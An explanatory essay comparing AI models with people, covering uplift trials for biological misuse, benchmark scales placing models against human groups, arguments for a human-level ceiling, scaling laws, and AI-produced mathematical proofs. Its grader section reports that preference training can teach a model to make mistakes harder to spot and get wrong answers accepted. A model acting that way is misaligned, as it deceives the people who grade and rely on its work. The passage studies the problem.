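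The coaching didn't significantly improve people's answers, partly because chatting left them less time to open search results. Many were also frustrated that the chatbot asked them questions when they wanted an answer. People may therefore not want to use a chatbot that makes them more careful.

The worry that chatbots make people more overconfident than search engines do goes beyond the evidence. In the Oxford trial, people using GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident in their choice of care as the control group, and about as accurate, while people using Command R+ were less confident. Using a search engine can itself raise confidence. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, Japanese students got 63.6% of diagnoses right unaided and 76.2% with Google, and their average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

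*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also reports that people vary a great deal in how much they rely on chatbots. Some trust wrong answers and others reject right ones. In the Oxford results, the clearest sign of misplaced trust came from GPT-4o's users, who were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although GPT-4o hadn't helped them.

### Uplift trials

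AI developers use the same comparison to judge whether a model is dangerous. In an uplift trial, testers give novices a task related to serious harm, such as the misuse of biology. One group has only the internet, and the other also has a model. Uplift is the difference the model makes. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second complete the task, the model has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.5.

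A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it would add to what people can already learn from textbooks and search engines. A model's score on a biology exam doesn't measure this, because those sources already contain much of the same knowledge. Safety policies focus on novices because they far outnumber specialists and need more help. For example, one threshold in the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy was whether a model could give novices meaningful help beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline constant, whereas ordinary control groups use an internet that contains more AI every year.

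The aim also changes how testers run the trial. The Oxford team wanted to know how well typical people do with a product as it is. Safety testers want to know how bad things could get, so they often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. They also need participants who try hard, because careless participants would make a dangerous model look safe.

OpenAI published an early comparison in January 2024, with 50 biologists and 50 students. Having GPT-4 as well as the internet raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The effect was much larger in a written planning exercise that Anthropic reported in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic decided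 that it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of help and released the model under stricter safeguards.

In practical work, however, a trial found no clear benefit from language models. The research organisation Active Site had 153 novices carry out laboratory tasks in mid-2025 and published the results in February 2026. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Laboratory work takes manual skill and practice as well as the knowledge that a written plan can copy directly from a model. So few people in either group finished the core series that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

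Also in February 2026, a team including researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio published a study that tested novices on biology problems they could work on at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat specialists with only the internet on three of the four tests that had a specialist baseline. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer, even with hours to spend on the harder problems.

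## Where do models stand on a scale from ordinary people to top specialists?

Every test so far has used its own questions, people and scoring, so nobody can combine a model's 94% on GPQA Diamond with its 13 out of 30 on HyperBrowseComp. Once models score near the top of a test, testers also switch to a harder one, which last year's models may never take.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and tests on a single scale.

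### How the scale works

Each model gets an ability score. Each test gets a difficulty and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on the test is then

σ(a(ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The steepness is how sharply the score rises with ability, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If the test mixes easy and hard questions, the score rises more gradually.

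An invented example shows how this links models that took different sets of tests. Suppose two tests have a steepness of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on the first test, which gives it an ability of 2. It scores 50% on the second test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model B takes only the second test and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 3. We can predict that B would score about 95% on the first test.

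Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 tests. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and test, and a program adjusted every ability, difficulty and steepness until the predictions came as close as possible to the real scores. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team had to choose a zero, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On their scale the first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

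The single number predicts models' scores fairly well. On tests with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI still describes the work as "just an early attempt".

### Adding people to the scale

It is hard to tell from an ability score of 2.65 whether to trust a model's answer about chemistry. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, placed groups of people on the same scale as the models. It collected published human scores on the same tests and treated each group as another model.

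The table shows the result and the scores the formula predicts on two invented tests. Both tests have a difficulty of 2.54, but one has a gentle slope (a = 1) and the other a steep one (a = 3).

| Group | Ability score | Expected score, gentle test | Expected score, steep test | When the best models reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 0.55 | 12% | 0.3% | December 2022 |
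| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | 27% | 5% | February 2024 |
| Specialists | 2.54 | 50% | 50% | May 2025 |
| Committees of specialists | 2.97 | 61% | 78% | No date given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 88% | 99.7% | October 2027 (forecast) |

On the gentle test, a skilled generalist's ability is 1 below the difficulty, which gives σ(−1) = 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. A specialist's ability equals the difficulty, which gives 50%. A one-point gap can therefore mean 27% versus 50% on this test and 5% versus 50% on another.

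The dates come from a straight line fitted to the abilities of the three best models at each time, which rises by about 0.82 points a year. By this measure, the best models matched ordinary people on technical questions within weeks of ChatGPT's release and had overtaken skilled generalists a little over a year later. This isn't quite a test of the rule of thumb, because the human scores come from studies with different time limits and tools, and many participants hadn't looked anything up.

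In March 2026, the Lab thought the leading models were close to the level of a committee of specialists, and they have probably passed it since. Epoch AI now publishes abilities on a stretched version of the scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, about half a point above GPT-5 on the original scale. The Lab's version of the scale puts GPT-5 at 2.81, so Fable 5 would be at about 3.3. The conversion is rough because the two versions don't use the same tests, but it places Fable 5 above the committees and well below the top performers. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models.

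### A few scores for each group

The human rows of the table look as solid as measurements of models, but most rest on two to four results each. The Lab lists these for its main analysis:

| Group | Human results |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 34.5% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects); 88.4% on ScienceQA (school science) |
| Skilled generalists | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond; 96.8% on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems); 40% on the hardest part of MATH (competition problems); 72.4% on OSWorld (tasks on a computer) |
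| Specialists | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond; 89.8% on MMLU |
| Committees of specialists | 35% on FrontierMath; 79.6% on PRBench Finance |
| Top performers | 90% on the hardest part of MATH; 90% on GeoBench (working out where a photograph was taken) |

Some of these figures are not ordinary group scores. The generalists' 40% on MATH comes from one computer science student, and the top performers' 90% comes from one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist. The specialists' MMLU score is an estimate by the test's creators. The PRBench Finance figure is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not the share of questions they would get right. The FrontierMath figure combines the successes of eight teams that worked separately.

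The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the guessing rate of 25% because the test favours questions that most generalists got wrong. The formula doesn't account for guessing or for how the questions were chosen, so it treats the score as ordinary evidence of low ability.

The top performers' position is the least certain. If someone scores 90%, the formula puts their ability above the test's difficulty by ln(9)/a, or about 2.2/a, where a is the steepness. That is 2.2 points if the steepness is 1 and 1.1 if it is 2. An error of that size in the steepness could shift the date when models reach the top performers' level by around 16 months. The Lab's range for that date, May 2027 to March 2028, includes only uncertainty about the trend in models, not about the top performers' position.

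In mathematics, models already seem to be ahead of the forecast. The Lab named FrontierMath among the hardest tests on its scale and considered the best human performances out of reach for the time being. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and models have also made mathematical discoveries of their own. A model that can do this would presumably have little trouble with the competition problems the medallist solved, but the single score doesn't show whether it could also beat the best GeoBench player.

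### How ordinary people came out above specialists

Before calculating these results, the Lab removed eight of the 38 tests: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. Most test common sense or simple visual reasoning, and people find them easy. On VPCT, which tests an intuitive grasp of physics, three volunteers got everything right. When the Lab put the eight tests back, its estimated ability for ordinary people was higher than for skilled generalists or specialists.

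The formula makes this almost unavoidable, because it gives whoever has the higher ability a higher expected score on every test. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, while skilled generalists scored 22%, so the formula has to rate it above them. On SimpleBench, a slightly later version, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 25%, while ordinary people scored 84%, so the formula has to rate it below ordinary people. Both ratings can be right only if ordinary people are more able than skilled generalists.

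Part of the problem is missing data. Researchers mostly give common-sense tests to ordinary people and hard science tests to everyone else. To fill some of the gaps, the Lab assumed that generalists and specialists would score 100% wherever ordinary people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above ordinary people, though ordinary people still ranked higher than they should. The Lab thinks that scores for ordinary people on hard tests would fix the rest.

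Such scores would probably put the groups of people in the right order, but they can't place GPT-4 consistently among them. If skilled generalists took SimpleBench, they would surely do at least as well as ordinary people. GPT-4 would then have to rank both above and below skilled generalists, which is impossible with a single score. People's abilities are roughly nested, in that someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can nearly always answer a question about everyday life, but models' abilities don't follow this order.

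With the eight tests removed, the claim that models overtook specialists in May 2025 applies only to technical and scientific tests, as the Lab makes clear. Anyone who repeats the claim without that condition is relying on a comparison that excludes the tests most favourable to people.

Models also differ from one another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their ability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. These differences are small compared with those between models and people, so a single number can rank models reasonably well but fail when people are included. Zhou and colleagues, in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use 18 separate scales to describe what a task demands and what a system can do. The result is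 harder to summarize, but it can show that a model is far ahead of a specialist in one respect and behind a teenager in another.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. Each has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Its creator, Philip of AI Explained, originally said that English speakers, including bright high school students, could score over 90% while the best models got less than half.

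The measured human score was lower, at 83.7%, and comes from nine people. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's page that tracks the results, they were native English speakers with at least high school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all nine people were equally good, the average would be uncertain by about 5 points either way, and differences between them would increase that uncertainty.

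Models took about two years to reach that score. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, got 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 76.4% on the SimpleBench leaderboard and GPT-5 had 56.7%, although GPT-5 was by then well above specialists on the Lab's technical scale. Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in June 2026. That September, Tabbit recorded 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

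These models are about level with the average person on such questions; a three-point lead over nine people doesn't establish that they are better. The scores no longer support the title of the test's website, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

### ARC-AGI-2

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 need no language or knowledge of the world. A test-taker sees a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and has to work out the unstated rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to resize coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) set out to make tasks that were "easy for humans, hard for AI".

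They tested people far more thoroughly than SimpleBench did. The 407 participants came from many occupations and worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They typically spent a little over two minutes on a puzzle. Neither their occupation nor their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles was clearly related to how well they did.

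Even so, the test has at least five human scores:

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, in whole or in part |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual puzzles |
| 62% | The same, including puzzles that the team later dropped |
| 53% or less | Estimated average on the hidden tasks used to rank models |

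The score is 100% because the team kept a task only if two people had solved at least part of it. If exactly two out of nine people solved each task, the score would still be 100%, but the average person would score 22%. Some very hard tasks also pass this filter by chance. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still about a one in four chance that at least two people in a group of nine will solve it.

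The lowest figure comes from an online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. It is based on an average of about 4.8 people solving each hidden task and an assumption that at least nine tried it. Chollet and colleagues report that two to ten people tried each task, so the true average success rate could be somewhat higher. The post gives two possible reasons why people did worse than the designers expected. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn more by skipping difficult tasks. Some tasks may also have had more than one reasonable answer.

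In May 2025 no model scored above 3%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Unlike the SimpleBench lead, this lead doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, because the models are far above every average in the table. The only human score they haven't reached is the 100%, which no individual is known to have achieved. The post had predicted that no score would ever go above 95%, but GPT-6.2's has.

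ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had already prepared a successor, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. About 500 members of the public tried them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who finished the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard. However, the model's score depended heavily on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, but at most 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes.

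For tests like these, designers look for tasks that people can do but current models can't, and they look for new ones when models catch up. A large human lead on the newest test therefore shows that some such tasks exist, but not how common they are in ordinary life.

### If models have passed specialists, why do specialists still have jobs?

A reader of the Lab's post objected that its claims couldn't be true in any plain sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and specialists are all still employable. The reader thought the group names obscured the Lab's actual finding that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which studies of time horizons had already made obvious.

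The Lab replied that reaching a specialist's level on these tests doesn't mean a model can replace a specialist, because the tests deliberately leave out the ambiguity, dealings with other people, judgement under uncertainty and long stretches of revision that real work involves. But it defended the narrower claim that models reach that level on the tests, since experts who took them with limited time did worse than the leading models. The Lab planned to add more complex tests and further scales for other kinds of ability.

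The objection fairly criticizes the labels. "Domain Expert", the Lab's name for its third group, suggests someone who can do a specialist's job, but the score only measures exam performance. Employment, however, is a rough measure of ability. Calculators have been better than accountants at arithmetic for decades, yet accountants still have jobs, because employers also pay people to take responsibility, to know the firm and its clients, and to notice when someone has asked the wrong question.

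Tests that imitate whole pieces of work come closer to what the reader had in mind. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives models long legal assignments, such as reviewing contracts and preparing filings, and requires them to work out what the client needs without exact instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 41.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 26.5%, though both score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Placing the legal scores on a human scale would require practising lawyers to complete the same assignments under the same marking.

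## Why might ability stall near the level of ordinary human work?

A chatbot learns from text that people wrote, is graded by people, and looks things up on pages that people published, so it seems natural that its ability should level off near theirs. Each of these three facts supports a separate argument for a ceiling, and the rising cost of training and the limited supply of text support two more. Some of these arguments imply a limit on every skill, while others imply a limit only on skills that nobody can check.

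### Can a model do more than imitate its authors?

In pretraining, a model scores better the more closely its predictions match what people wrote. If most people give the same wrong date for a battle, predicting that date scores best. A model that matched human writing perfectly would make the same mistakes as people, equally often, and pretraining would not reward it for correcting them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that if all authors answer the same questions equally often, a model that exactly reproduces their mix of answers can't do better on average than the best of them.

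In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, replies that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list numbers with their two prime factors, such as "10,403 = 101 × 103". The author only had to multiply 101 by 103, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor 10,403, a task that becomes extremely hard for large numbers. A model also has to predict results that a scientist could copy from an instrument.

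Pretraining therefore keeps rewarding better predictions long after a model has reached human ability. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but as one reader of his post objected, the difficulty of a goal doesn't show how close any real model will get to it.

People are rather bad at the prediction task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read extracts from web pages and guessed each next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than the rest.

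Part of the gap arose because the software splits words in odd ways that the players hadn't learned. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. Models can also win because they have stored facts such as the names of obscure places, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that they may still be poor at planning. The small models that beat people at prediction wrote much less coherent text than people do. So models passed human level early at prediction, the task they are trained on, which is a different task from answering questions.

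Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in chess. They trained small models on games from the website Lichess, leaving out every player above a chosen rating. The models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

They did so only when the program nearly always played the move to which the model gave the highest probability. A weak player may choose sensible moves for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is usually decent, so choosing it works like taking a vote. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

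### When does a vote beat the voters?

Suppose 11 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance of this is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The total is about 75%. The group does much better than its members although none of them knows more than the others.

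The gain depends on their mistakes being independent. If all 11 take their answer from the same website, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 60% of the time. Real mistakes are usually partly shared. Suppose 40% of the questions involve a popular misconception, so that each person is right only 30% of the time on those and 80% on the others.

| Questions | Share of the test | One person is right | Majority of 11 is right |
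|---|---|---|---|
| Without a misconception | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| With a misconception | 40% | 30% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 62% |

Each person still averages 60%, but the vote now adds only two points. It nearly eliminates scattered mistakes but makes shared ones more common. With more voters, the majority would approach 100% on the first row and 0% on the second, and its overall score would fall back to 60%.

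A third chess model learned from players rated up to 1500 but failed to beat them, and shared errors may explain why. Zhang and colleagues found that these stronger players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer errors that differed between players for a majority vote to remove. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

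A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used invented facts so that the model couldn't know any of them beforehand. After training on text from 100 simulated authors, each of whom knew a fifth of the facts, the model got more than 80% right. But the simulated authors made independent mistakes, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

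Models can also benefit when experts write more about their subject than other people do, as lawyers do about law and toxicologists do about methanol. If a model learns mainly from experts in each subject, it can approach specialist level in many fields at once, although no single author could. This fails where non-experts write more than experts, as they may well do about diets.

### Do larger models bring ever smaller gains?

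The argument from cost accepts that models can pass their authors but holds that each further step becomes too expensive. It rests on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p) over many pieces of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text in its training. A and B set the size of the penalties for having a limited model and limited data, and α and β set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and data, because no one can fully predict what a person will write next.

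In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to several hundred training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights, these values give the following results.

| Pieces of training text | Penalty for limited data | Total loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 1.908 | 0.029 |
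| 5.6 trillion | 0.111 | 1.884 | 0.024 |
| 11.2 trillion | 0.091 | 1.865 | 0.020 |

Each doubling of the training text takes twice as much new text as the one before and lowers the loss by less. The first doubling lowers it by 1.5%, which raises the typical probability of the right next piece of text from about 14.4% to 14.8%. Halving the penalty for limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the curve in 2024 and estimated that each doubling cuts the penalty by 22% instead of 18%, but the gains still shrink.

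The formula has no term for human ability, however. The floor, E, comes from the unpredictability of text, and people's loss is far above it. The loss kept falling smoothly as models passed people at prediction. To explain a stall at the level of an ordinary person's research, someone would have to show that the curve happens to flatten there.

Loss is also a poor guide to the quality of answers, because it averages over every piece of text and most pieces hardly matter. Suppose a chatbot's 300-piece answer about a visa appeal depends on one number, the days left to appeal. If a better model raises the probability of the right number from 20% to 80%, the answer goes from usually wrong to usually right. The loss on that piece falls by ln 4, or about 1.39, but the average loss over the whole answer falls by less than 0.005, about a sixth of the drop from the first doubling in the table.

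Small gains in accuracy at each step can also produce large gains on long tasks. If a search takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the search 35% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A model's loss can also fall without improving its answers, since a model that gets better at predicting advertisements will have a lower loss but give the same advice about visas.

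The formula describes only pretraining. Developers can also improve a model with reinforcement learning or let it compute for longer before answering, so telling whether progress has slowed overall requires measurements as well as the formula.

### What happens when the human text runs out?

A shortage of text would end the doublings. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable pieces of text, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure allows for poor quality and for using some text more than once. Epoch AI expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had.

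Developers rarely publish the size of their training sets now, but Alibaba reported using 36 trillion pieces of text for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A training set that size could double only about three times before reaching 300 trillion, when there would be no text left to add. By the formula above, those doublings would cut the penalty for limited data by about 45%.

One response is to have models write more text. Alibaba used earlier models to produce textbooks, questions with answers, and computer code to train Qwen3. Such text can present known material in more useful forms, but a model that learns from its own unchecked writing can learn its own mistakes. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model learns only from the previous one's output, rare material disappears and the text eventually becomes nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found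 the same year that keeping the original human text alongside the new text prevents this collapse. Answers from language models vary less than web pages do, so training on too many of them could still narrow what later models know.

Model-generated text is most useful for training when something independent can check it. For example, a model can attempt a programming problem a hundred times, a computer can run the attempts, and the ones that work become training material that no person had to write.

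Reinforcement learning uses such checks directly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that had learned to solve mathematics problems by having its final answers marked automatically, with no worked solutions to copy. Its score on a competition for high school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. Chess is a more extreme case, because the models that learned only from weak players' games stopped at a rating of about 1500, whereas AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat the best chess programs of its day.

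A serious objection to the DeepSeek result is that models without reinforcement learning often solved just as many problems if they had hundreds of attempts at each, as Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to find more reliably the solutions it could already find by luck. That would still help a user who sees only one answer, but it would limit how much the method can extend a model's ability by itself.

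A shortage of human text is therefore a much smaller problem for mathematics and programming than for subjects where a computer can't check the answers. A program can't, for instance, generate large numbers of reliable examples of good advice about a family quarrel.

### Can graders reward answers better than they can recognise?

When computers can't grade a model's work, people usually do, often by choosing the better of two answers. If these graders can't tell an excellent answer from a merely convincing one, both get the same reward, so training doesn't push the model toward the excellent one.

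Suppose a model's reports contain ten mistakes on average and graders can spot six. Training could remove those six and leave the other four, since graders don't penalize mistakes they miss. If making a mistake harder to spot is easier than avoiding it, training will also reward that.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed something like this in 2024, when they had people with limited time judge a model's answers before and after it was trained on human preferences. The training didn't make the model more accurate, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks. The scientists who compared OpenScholar's answers with those of human researchers had only about five minutes for each comparison. Marks given that quickly would have the same weakness if a developer used them for training.

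However, people can often recognise an answer that they could never have produced. A striking example appeared in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It holds that if such a rule passes a certain test, which ensures that it never merges two neighbouring inputs, then it never merges any two inputs at all. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a rule for three numbers that breaks the conjecture:

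F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Anyone with some school algebra can put (0, 0, −1/4) and then (1, −3/2, 13/2) into the rule and get (−1/4, 0, 0) both times. A somewhat longer calculation shows that the rule passes the test. Finding the rule was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains that about 1,300 terms have to cancel, so trying rules at random would almost certainly fail. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a computer on the day of the announcement.

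Long proofs are harder for people to check, but mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. People still have to make sure the program is checking the right claim. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of another AI-written proof. The Lean version assumes two older theorems, and the researchers compared both with the original publications by hand.

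Other work is much harder to mark, as these examples show.

| Task | How someone can check the result | How much graders hold models back |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | A computer checks every step | Hardly at all, if the theorem is stated correctly |
| Fixing a program | Run it on test cases | A little, because tests miss some faults |
| Finding an obscure fact | Follow the evidence to its source | A little |
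| Forecasting next year's inflation | Wait a year | Not much, but the marks arrive slowly |
| Reviewing research on back pain | Specialists read the studies | A lot, if they have little time |
| Advising someone whether to move abroad | Nobody may ever know | A lot |

Graders can improve too, by taking longer, consulting a specialist, or using another model to point out possible errors. A model can also learn more than its graders know if the graders make different mistakes, just as a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments of this kind at OpenAI, in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed that model. But if all the graders share a taste for confident, well-organised prose, the model will learn that taste too.

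This limit is the most plausible of the five for everyday research. It would keep models near the level of work that graders can judge, which is often above what those graders could write themselves. It applies to some questions far more than others.

### Can research on the web go beyond what people have published?

A model with a search tool reads pages that people wrote. Its best possible report on a subject might therefore be a perfect summary of what is already known, which a patient person could also have written.

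For finding facts, this is largely right. If nobody has published whether a village school has a free place in September, searching the web won't reveal it, but an ordinary person can phone the school. A model that only reads the web also can't taste the water, inspect the roof or ask the neighbours, and it can't correct an error that every source repeats unless something else on the web contradicts it.

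Two published facts can together imply something that nobody has written down. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used published papers to suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which blood flow to the fingers suddenly drops. Some papers linked the disease to thick blood, and others, from a different field, found that fish oil makes blood thinner. A later clinical trial found that fish oil helped some patients.

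There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 published findings, more than anyone has time to consider. A model trained on a wide range of text is well placed to look for useful ones. Abreu and colleagues studied a simple version of this, in which one simulated author knows that a person works for a company and another knows where the company is based. A model trained on what both authors write can infer where the person probably works, although neither author knew.

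Mathematics is the best place to see how much this kind of combination can achieve, because there it can be a complete proof. In medicine, it is only a good guess until someone tests it on patients.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a carefully chosen grid gives slightly more pairs when n is large, and believed that no arrangement could give many more. He thought the number of pairs could be at most n^(1 + ε), where ε shrinks towards zero as n grows.

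In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model that hadn't been trained specifically for mathematics proved Erdős wrong. OpenAI (2026) had given it a collection of his problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model builds a grid in a space of many dimensions and flattens it onto the plane, using number theory that specialists already knew.

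Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and published a simpler version with their comments. Thomas Bloom writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove what nearly everyone believed, expect more exotic kinds of number to help, and know the relevant theory well. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and considered a similar route, but he found it intimidating and made no progress.

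The nine experts disagree about how remarkable the model's thinking was. Arul Shankar sees original and ingenious ideas in it. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's. Even if Wood is right, nobody had found one in 80 years, and few ordinary people doing research could assemble such a group.

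Timothy Gowers proposes a way to think about the difficulty of a proof. Imagine giving an expert hints in the form of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. If the expert needs k of these choices and then takes time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k combinations. Ten choices mean about 1,000 combinations, and 40 mean about a trillion. A machine that can make a thousand times as many attempts as a person therefore gains only about ten choices.

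Gowers guesses that the unit distance problem needed fairly few hints because many of the ideas were already in the literature. This fits the view that models can work on a problem at length and draw on wide reading, but still lack deep new ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also said that groundbreaking ideas were beyond the models of May 2026. But Gowers bet that AI mathematics was "not about to reach a plateau".

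Events over the following six months supported his view. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September and released 706 further results in October. In November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. In March, Tao had said that proving the hypothesis would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians will need months to find out which of these the proof contains.

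People contributed more to some of these results than to others. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The unit distance result is the clearest evidence of what models can do alone, because nobody helped the model once it had the problem.

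That result is enough to refute a general human ceiling, because the model had learned from human text and no human text contained the answer. Anyone who still expects a ceiling has to say which tasks it applies to and why it doesn't apply to mathematics.

### Why a theorem says little about a tax question

Mathematics suits models unusually well because its questions include all the information needed to answer them, outside events can't change the answers, and checking eventually exposes a wrong proof. But someone who asks how rent from a flat abroad is taxed may not say where they live, the rules may have changed recently, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed until the tax office contacts them.

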